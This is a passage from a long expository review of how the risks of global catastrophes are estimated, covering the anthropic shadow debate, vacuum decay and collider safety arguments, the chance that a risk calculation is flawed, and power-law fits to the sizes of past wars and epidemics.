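By their account, the bias affects estimates of a hazard's frequency only if the hazard could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and the evidence comes mainly from Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, super-eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Several of these meet the last condition only partly, because astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and our survival biases neither count. The bias hardly affects estimates for wars and ordinary epidemics, because very few of them could have killed everyone.

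Super-eruptions are the best remaining candidate for this bias, because all the evidence of them comes from Earth. But a Q of 0.9 is far too high if volcanologists are right to doubt that a single eruption could end the species. If each super-eruption had a 5% chance of doing so, survivors would find, on average, 95% of the true number in their past. That error is tiny compared with the uncertainty in Rougier and colleagues' return period.

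The bias is also weaker for older events. If an asteroid more than 10 km wide had struck a century ago, there might be nobody to study the crater. The one that struck about 65 million years ago, at Chicxulub in Mexico, caused a mass extinction but left enough time for mammals to diversify and for humans to evolve. Ćirković (2007) argues in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that humans would not exist if that asteroid had been either much smaller or much larger. Only an event that permanently sterilised the planet would stay hidden no matter how long ago it happened.

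Ćirković and colleagues looked for this pattern in a plot of known craters by size and age, and pointed out that large recent craters are missing. This is weak evidence, because if impacts on the scale of Chicxulub happen about once in 100 million years, there is a 74% chance of finding none in the last 30 million years even without a selection effect. A reader on the forum LessWrong replotted the data in a post titled *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* and found even less sign of a shadow, with one crater in the large, recent part of the plot that was supposed to be empty.

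### Using the Earth's date of formation

Some cosmic disasters would leave no survivors, so Q is 1 and the historical record is useless under the toy model. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for other evidence about such disasters. They include the collapse of a planet into a black hole and its conversion into "strange matter" by a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that turns ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Another is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space in a lower energy state expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

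For most of these disasters, researchers used evidence from objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. If another planet in the solar system had collapsed, its mass would still pull on its neighbours, and astronomers would have detected its pull. They can also see intact planets around other stars, and many stars more than 10 billion years old.

This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, because light from the destruction arrives at the same moment as the destruction itself. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay reaches any given region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region is still intact t years after the Big Bang is exp(−t/τ), the same formula as for a quiet spell between eruptions. A planet can form late only in a region that has stayed intact until then. If τ were short, nearly all observers would therefore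 live on planets that formed early.

The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of when habitable planets form, multiplied it by exp(−t/τ) and calculated what share of observers would live on planets that formed as late as the Earth or later. The share falls below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. The time observers take to evolve doesn't affect the result, so long as it doesn't depend on when their planet formed. They concluded that such disasters strike at most about once in a billion years. The limit covers only natural events, though it also applies to disasters caused by particle colliders if nature produces the same collisions more often.

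The first version of the argument was too broad. A reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, pointed out that if a hazard destroys existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive five billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date is then no evidence about the hazard. In the revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the date only for vacuum decay, which also destroys the places where later planets would have formed.

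### Survival as evidence

The main objection to the anthropic shadow is that survival is evidence about risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that survivors' records tend to understate the rate of lethal catastrophes, but that long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that these two effects cancel.

In the toy model, suppose that the record covers eleven periods and contains one catastrophe, which people survived, and that every catastrophe has a 90% chance of being lethal. Two hypotheses about the true rate are 1 in 11 per period, which matches the record, and 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher.

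The chance of surviving all eleven periods, (1 − PQ)^11, is 39% at the low rate and 0.14% at the high rate, so survival favours the low rate by 281 to 1. Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one catastrophe in the record is about 10% at the low rate and 39% at the high rate, which favours the high rate by 3.9 to 1. This second effect is the one Ćirković and colleagues describe. Multiplying the two sets of odds gives 72 to 1 in favour of the low rate.

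Ignoring lethality and treating the catastrophes like tosses of a biased coin would also give 72 to 1. The single catastrophe had a 10% chance of sparing humanity under both hypotheses, so that number makes no difference to the comparison. If the true rate is 1 in 2, survivors will find a rate 5.5 times too low, as Ćirković and colleagues say. But it doesn't follow that survivors who find a rate of 1 in 11 should multiply it by 5.5.

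Thomas traces the opposite intuition to an analogy with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. But the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish, whereas people are much more likely to exist after eleven dangerous periods if catastrophes are rare. Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and who can clearly count Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate.

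### Which observers to count

Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to explain why the 281 to 1 ratio should not count. They could argue that nobody can observe their own non-existence, so nobody should treat their existence as evidence. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests this argument with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carries no information, the player has no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. Yet players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for those who switch.

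*Anthropically blind*, a LessWrong post, makes the related objection that the anthropic shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning roughly that a person planning before the danger would not choose to reason that way after it. A commenter admits that this argument is awkward to apply to the Cold War, because people born later had no chance to plan beforehand.

A better defence starts from the premise that there are probably many inhabited planets. If there are enough of them, some will have observers in the eleventh period at either rate, so the existence of such observers is not evidence for either rate. The inference then depends on how likely any one observer was to be among them, and there are two common rules for judging this. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, called the *reference class*. Under the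 *self-indication assumption*, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

The table shows these rules applied to the same example, assuming that the rate is the same on every planet and that each surviving planet has the same population in every period.

| Treatment of survival | Odds from survival | Odds from the record | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
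| Ordinary evidence, or self-indication | 281 to 1 for the low rate | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate | 72 to 1 for the low rate |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 31 to 1 for the low rate | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate | 8 to 1 for the low rate |
| Self-sampling only from people in the eleventh period | Even | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |

The shadow appears only in the last row. In the middle row, survival is weaker evidence of a low rate because a low rate also means many more people in later periods, which makes a random person less likely to live in the eleventh. This is a form of the *doomsday argument*, which infers from people's early place in history that few people will come after them.

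The self-sampling assumption alone does not produce an anthropic shadow, as *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (Taylor, 2023) shows for a single inhabited planet. In its example, the Cold War carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Humanity survives in 1% of the first kind of world and 90% of the second, so a survivor should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. Taylor gets this answer under both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. A reader worked out in the comments that the shadow returns if many planets share the same risk and the reference class includes only people who live after nuclear war became possible.

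Defenders can reply that the universe probably contains many inhabited planets, and that anyone who reasons about observers has to choose some reference class. They can also point to an accepted use of the same reasoning, which the writer Scott Alexander raised in a 2024 forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Most planets can't support life, but nobody should be surprised to live on one that can, because observers could not live anywhere else. If that is a good reason not to treat the Earth's mild climate as typical, it may also be a reason not to treat the Earth's quiet history as typical.

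That comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the anthropic shadow argument does. The Earth's climate is a poor guide to other planets but a good guide to the Earth, and the same may be true of its catastrophes. Ćirković originally asked in 2007 whether the Earth's history is typical of habitable planets, and the selection effect is a real problem for that question. It matters much less for a forecast about the Earth. If dangerous and safe planets exist in equal numbers, people in the eleventh period will mostly be living on the safe ones, which again gives 281 to 1, even with the narrowest reference class.

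The narrow reference class is also hard to define outside a toy model. Crisford asks whether it should contain observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's development, or 100,000 years after their species acquired language. Bostrom has argued that conclusions of this kind are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class. He rejects the doomsday argument for failing that test, and the anthropic shadow, which he helped to name, seems to fail it too.

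Thomas's argument depends on the disputable premise that people who know who they are should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever live. Some theories of self-locating belief imply otherwise, and Thomas expects disagreement. But anyone who rejects the premise would also have to depart from the known chances of an ordinary coin toss whenever the result affected the size of the future population. That seems hard to accept, and the critics have the better case.

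If they are right, the corrections for observer bias are unnecessary. Thomas finds that the survival limit on natural extinction needs no adjustment, and that the limit on vacuum decay can be tighter than Tegmark and Bostrom thought. Using only the fact that this region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, Thomas puts τ at 4.5 billion years or more, while Tegmark and Bostrom put it at 2.5 billion or more at the same level of confidence. Thomas's figure limits the chance of vacuum decay in the next century to about 1 in 45 million, and theirs limits it to about 1 in 25 million.

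## Particle colliders and the chance that a risk calculation is wrong

When physicists calculate that a disaster has a 1 in 45 million chance, a serious mistake on their part may be more likely than the disaster. *Argument error* is the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind a risk estimate is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how to allow for it in *Probing the Improbable*.

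Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. Better data that cut the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would not remove the risk from a flawed argument, because the proof could be wrong.

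The correction matters only when the reported probability is very small. If the reported risk were 10%, the same assumptions would change it by about 0.01 percentage points.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, which describes how the world works in general, its model, which applies the theory to the case, and its calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then

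P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The model's reliability depends on the theory's, but calculation errors can occur whatever the theory. The theory only has to be adequate for the problem, even if it isn't exactly true. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is good enough to predict an asteroid's path but not to describe electrons in an atom.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the flow of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside.

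The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 relied on a bad model. The American designers understood the relevant physics, but they left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. This may be the closest precedent for a collider accident, since leading physicists ran the test and knew the stakes were high.

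NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units, but NASA's software expected metric ones. Such errors can stay hidden for years. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in a standard Java search routine because it appeared only with very long lists.

To estimate how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions in biomedical journals. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. One study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one in a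 thousand chance of error in each simple calculation is not unreasonable, and that the chance of a flaw in a whole argument is probably higher.

This evidence is indirect and comes mostly from medicine. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying that may not have affected any conclusion, whereas retractions include only the flaws that somebody noticed. One in a thousand is a reasonable figure for an argument that nobody has independently checked, but only as a guess.

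### Cosmic rays and strangelets

Physicists have had to defend two particle colliders against claims that they might destroy the Earth: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that collisions might trigger vacuum decay or create a black hole or a strangelet that would convert the planet into strange matter.

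The usual reply is that such high-energy collisions already happen naturally, and the Earth has survived them. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some arrive with far more energy than any collider can provide. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has received the equivalent of about a billion.

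This argument works well for vacuum decay but has a gap for strangelets. A cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so anything it creates flies off at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet moving slowly enough to survive, so the Moon's long survival might not be relevant to collider risk.

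Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed this gap by considering collisions between two cosmic rays in space. A few of these are nearly head-on and would produce slow strangelets, which would collect in the gas that forms stars. A star containing a dangerous strangelet would eventually turn into strange matter and explode like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause at most half that many. From this they calculated that the risk from each RHIC collision was below 1 in 10^19. With 20 billion collisions a year, the annual risk was less than 2 in a billion.

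Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this derivation. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the limit. The possibility of error would add more risk than the limit allows if a flawed derivation left a chance of disaster above 1 in 1.5 million per year.

The limit is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the astronomical evidence is consistent with no risk at all. The chance that the argument is wrong weakens the guarantee that the risk is below 2 in a billion, but it is not evidence that strangelets exist.

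Tegmark and Bostrom found a selection effect that Ord and colleagues cite as a demonstrated flaw in a collider safety argument. If Thomas is right, the argument needed no correction. Kent found clearer mistakes, including one by Dar and colleagues, who wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their own limit allowed, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed within that time.

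The official safety study, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), was corrected in a similar way. Its first version described some of its limits on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although one of those limits allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. After Kent objected, the team withdrew the description and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical case for safety sufficient, because strangelets small enough for a collider to make are unlikely to be stable and a high-energy collision is a poor way to make them. Kent's paper also contained an error, misstating one of the team's limits by a factor of two, which he corrected only in 2015.

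### Black holes and overlapping arguments

The LHC could make microscopic black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave three arguments that such black holes would be harmless.

Their first argument is that the black holes would vanish almost at once, with an expected lifetime of about 10^−27 seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes lose energy by radiation, and quantum mechanics implies more generally that a heavy object made from ordinary particles can decay back into them. However, nobody has directly observed Hawking radiation, and a few physicists have questioned its derivation.

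If the black holes did not decay, most would at first carry an electric charge from the particles that formed them. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped any charged black holes that cosmic rays created, and both still exist. The black holes would therefore be dangerous only if they lost their charge but did not decay, even though the two processes depend on similar quantum effects. If physicists are wrong about decay, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge as well, in which case the cosmic-ray argument applies.

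The third argument covers black holes that are both stable and neutral. How fast they would grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. If it is larger, the Earth could be gone in tens of thousands of years, so the LHC's safe operation so far is no evidence against this scenario. But black holes made by cosmic rays would then also have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, long ago, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

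Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument can still hold if the one before it fails. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The arguments are not fully independent, since the second and third both depend on cosmic rays, and Kent had already warned that limits from astronomy also rest on theory. But the link between decay and loss of charge makes the dangerous combination less likely.

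The German astrophysicist Rainer Plaga soon challenged the third argument. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of the dispute, describes his two objections. The first was that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs without stopping. The second used a different model of black-hole decay, in which a black hole beside the collider could release energy like a nuclear explosion. Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that the second scenario was inconsistent. According to Johnson, they never answered the first objection. Even if that objection is correct, it weakens only the argument from white dwarfs, not the other two.

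### How small is small enough?

Applying the formula to the LHC requires deciding how much risk to accept. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. Since destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, P(X|¬A)P(¬A) would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with CERN's report.

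This is the weakest part of their case, because they have no evidence about the chance of disaster given a flaw. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the machine dangerous. Even if the white-dwarf calculation were wrong, black holes would threaten the Earth only if extra dimensions existed on the right scale and the black holes shed their charge without decaying. Physicists could reasonably put the chance of all that well below 0.15%, but they would be relying on their own judgement rather than on the published calculation.

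Kent had already asked what risk would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues' main upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people, or 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths is an ordinary expected-value calculation, though the head of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd".

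Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the risk to a handful of people should stay below one in a million per year. Scaling this up to the world's population gives a limit of about 10^−15 per year. If future generations count equally and humanity could last a billion years, the limit falls to 10^−22. No single safety argument could plausibly meet even the 10^−15 limit. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given that flaw would have to be below one in a trillion.

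Kent considers several replies, including that his limits ignore the benefits of research. He partly accepts this, but notes that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible. Another reply is the "asteroid test", which permits any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not excuse an avoidable one, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year. The comparison with 120 certain deaths is more convincing than the limit of 10^−15, which applies a rule for local hazards to a very different problem. But the comparison counts against the experiment only if the astronomical limit is the sole reason to think the experiment safe.

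### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. They agree that it could in general, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error nearly always raises the total. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers an estimate that is close to certainty. The size of the change still depends on P(X|¬A), which is poorly known.

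Another objection is that the method seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel. With colliders, physicists have described specific mechanisms and then argued against them, and a mistake in those arguments would not affect the risks of running and not running the collider equally. The method therefore needs some prior judgement about which mechanisms deserve attention.

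The method also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The risk in the original example is then 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

Johnson applied similar reasoning to the courts, where opponents had tried to stop the LHC. He argued that judges cannot settle disputes in physics but can assess how likely the scientists are to be wrong, by asking how new the theory is, how carefully others have checked the work, and whether groupthink or self-interest might have affected it. His preliminary assessment was unfavourable to CERN, though he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance", Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger",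 and a CERN committee then excluded "any possibility" of danger. Mangano was also one of the five people who wrote the CERN review that relied on his paper.

Johnson also criticises CERN for moving from an argument based on decay in 2003 to one based on cosmic rays in 2008. That seems too harsh, because the 2008 review kept the decay argument and added the cosmic-ray one. Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments in this way, along with independent replication and a "red team" of experts whose job is to make the case for danger.

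Kent wanted physicists to do such research well before an experiment begins. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, did so for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would capture, considered new ways nature might produce them, and ruled out charged stable black holes.

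## Wars and natural pandemics, estimated from the sizes of past ones

Hundreds of wars and epidemics have been recorded, but almost all were far too small to count as global catastrophes. To estimate the chance of a much larger one, researchers fit a curve to the sizes of the recorded events and extend it beyond the largest.

### The power law

The usual curve is a *power law*. If it holds for all events of at least size x₀, the chance that one of them turns out larger than x is

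P(size above x) = (x/x₀)^(−α).

The exponent α determines how quickly the chance falls as x grows. Making x ten times larger multiplies the chance by 10^(−α). Suppose an epidemic has already killed a million people. If α is 2, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching ten million deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 100 million. If α is 0.5, the chances are about 1 in 3 and 1 in 10. A distribution like the second has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme events are rare but still frequent enough to account for most of the total harm.

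When α is 1 or less, the average size has no finite value. With α at 0.5, events ten times larger are about a third as common, so together they cause about three times as many deaths. Each further tenfold increase in size roughly triples the deaths again, so the total has no limit. In a real list of events, the average jumps each time an event sets a new size record, however long the list is.

The true average can't be infinite, because no event can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dealt with this by stretching the scale. They replaced each death toll Y with

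Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where H is the world population and L is the smallest toll in the analysis. With 7.7 billion people alive, a toll of 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million, a toll of half of humanity becomes 5.3 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. They fitted the curve to Z, which has no upper limit, and then converted the result back into deaths. For large wars, this gave an average two to three times the plain average of the recorded tolls. The correction hardly changes any recorded event, so the data can't show whether it has the right shape near the limit.

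### Wars since 1823

In the 1940s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at random, at a constant rate. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested this model on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), explains the method and results. Clauset measured size by battle deaths, which exclude most civilian deaths. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths, but 70–85 million deaths in total.

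Both of Richardson's claims fit the record. The power law holds for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an α of 0.53. Clauset reports 1.53 because his formula gives the chance of a war of an exact size, rather than of at least that size. About 28 wars above the threshold begin per century. The Second World War had roughly 2,400 times the threshold number of battle deaths, and the power law implies that 2,400^(−0.53), or 1.6%, of wars above the threshold should be at least that large. A century should bring an average of 28 × 0.016, or about 0.46, such wars, which gives a 37% chance of at least one. Clauset averaged over many fits to resampled data and got 43%.

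The same arithmetic gives a 13% chance per century of a war with ten times the battle deaths of the Second World War. If civilians died in the same proportion, such a war would kill around a tenth of humanity. But changing α by Clauset's margin of error, 0.07 in either direction, gives a range of 6% to 24%. Even that range assumes that the power law holds for wars larger than any observed.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues looked for a mechanism that could produce such a fat tail in war sizes. For wars between 1946 and 2008, they divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's and found that fighting was about as likely to intensify as to subside. Each further year of war carried a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Their simulations without escalation produced too few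 large wars between states, but when they included escalation, the simulated sizes came close to the real ones.

Very large civil wars tended to subside, but the researchers found no such tendency in large wars between states, perhaps because governments can conscript, tax and bring in allies. This makes the extrapolation slightly more plausible. The researchers had yearly changes for only 18 wars between states, so they used the pattern from civil wars and multiplied the starting sizes by 20. They got the best match when they made escalation twice as fast.

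### The long peace

Large wars have been less frequent since 1945, a pattern historians call the "long peace". Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. By this standard, ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To find out whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly drew a new size for each at random from the historical list. The risk never changes in these simulated histories, yet 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939, and 11% contained one as violent as 1914–1939. Clauset concluded that chance can't be ruled out as an explanation for the long peace. He told the magazine Nautilus that, at the same rate of large wars, the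 peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. He added that a model with information about who fought and why might shorten that time.

The 62% is the chance of a peaceful period anywhere in the record, and the chance of one falling after the Second World War is much lower. Clauset, Walter and colleagues count 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had an unchanged one in four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones would be about 6%. Scholars singled out the long peace after noticing that the period was peaceful, which is a reason to prefer Clauset's broader test. But nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from 1945, which is an independent reason to look for a change that year.

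Five large wars out of 38 is also close to what a halved risk would produce, so Clauset's result doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. He accepts that so few wars make the test weak, and argues that the data rule out only a dramatic change. He also suggests that peace among European powers may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, in which case a worldwide count would hide a real change.

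Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts since the year 1, including civil wars and mass killings by governments. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. The gaps varied by more than that, so several decades without such a conflict are weak evidence of a decline. Their α was about 0.67, higher than Clauset's.

The choice of units also matters. Spagat and van Weezel's reply to Clauset, *On the decline of war*, uses deaths per 100,000 people in the world to measure the chance that a random person will die in a war. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, as if doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He says the population has grown so fast that the adjustment nearly always produces an apparent decline. Deaths per head is the right measure of the risk to a given person,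 but it can't show that large wars have become less likely to start or to escalate.

Two analyses give the long peace more support. *Pi-Change* (2026) introduces a method for finding dates at which a series of data changes, and applies it to battle deaths. The dates it finds fit the idea that large conflicts have become less lethal over the past 80 years. However, the analysis assumed in advance that 1914 and 1939 were likely dates for a change, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also identifies a change in battle deaths, and tries to date it more precisely from how often books use words such as "anti-war". This works only if attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same moment, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. Neither analysis settles the dispute, since both draw on much the same short list of wars.

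### Epidemics since 429 BC

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and got an α of 0.62. Their correction for the finite population raised the overall average to 7 million. They argue that governments should prepare for extremes, and that comparing deaths from an epidemic with deaths from car accidents is a mistake because car accidents can't multiply as infections can.

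The estimate of α is uncertain because there have been so few large epidemics. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate give a range from about 0.4 to 1.7, and Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might show a finite average.

They also tested whether bad historical data could explain the result. They changed every death toll at random by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the list, and removed up to seven epidemics in another 10,000. The fitted α stayed below 1. But the errors in the old records are much larger than 20%. Estimates in their own sources for the plague of Justinian, which began in 541, range from 25 to 100 million deaths. Their figure for the Black Death is 137.5 million, or 35% of humanity, but 10% is a more reasonable central estimate. Their figure for COVID-19, from April 2020, is 133,500 deaths, and the confirmed toll has since grown more than fiftyfold. Random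 changes mostly cancel out across a list, but a shared bias would not, such as a tendency among chroniclers to exaggerate the worst disasters.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same list and questioned whether the death tolls follow a power law. Corral fitted a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. This distribution has a finite average, yet 72 epidemics simulated from it looked almost the same as the real ones on Cirillo and Taleb's own tests. The power law fitted about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The fitted α also kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, which should happen with a log-normal distribution but not with a true power law.

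The estimated share of epidemics that would kill at least a tenth of the present population depends more on the cut-off than on which of the two curves is used. Corral's log-normal implies that about 0.3% of epidemics on such a list would be that large, and Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies about 0.4%. Corral also fitted a power law to every epidemic above 33,000 deaths, which has an α of only 0.34 and implies nearly 2%. Corral is right that the data can't establish an infinite average, but all three curves imply a real chance of an epidemic far larger than COVID-19.

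### The yearly chance of a COVID-sized epidemic

The sizes of past epidemics give the chance that an epidemic becomes large once it has begun. To estimate a yearly probability, researchers also need to know how often epidemics begin. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. For the 182 with known deaths and duration, they calculated an *intensity*, the share of humanity killed per year. The intensities followed a curve whose tail is a power law with an α of 0.71, and adding random errors of up to 50% to each intensity made little difference.

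Because the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, Marani and colleagues let the frequency change but kept the distribution of intensities fixed. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year. They estimate that an epidemic at least that intense would occur on average once every 91 years at the frequency of epidemics at the time, and once every 400 years at the frequency recorded between 2000 and 2019.

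COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per 1,000, when the paper was written. The paper estimates a return period of 59 years for a pandemic of that intensity, or a 1.7% chance per year. It then assumes that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, a factor taken from models of some countries. This raises the return period to 209 years, which means a chance of about 0.5% per year, or 38% over a hundred-year lifetime. The paper presents the 38% as the chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, but it applies to the higher death rate assumed without those measures. At the recorded death rate, the 59-year return period gives an 82% chance over the same lifetime.

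Marani and colleagues consider it possible that environmental change will make new diseases emerge three times as often in the coming decades, which would raise the 38% to 76%. These estimates combine the sizes of epidemics before modern medicine with the present frequency of outbreaks, so they are better read as the risk from a disease that medicine can't treat than as a forecast of deaths.

### From a base rate to a forecast

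Teams in a 2022 forecasting tournament used a simpler method. They estimated how often a natural pathogen has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams, who described the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that most teams used a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% per year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 = 21% and 1 − (1 − 0.0035)^78 = 24%.

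The full range that teams mentioned, from 0.1% to 0.5% per year, gives anything from 8% to 32%.

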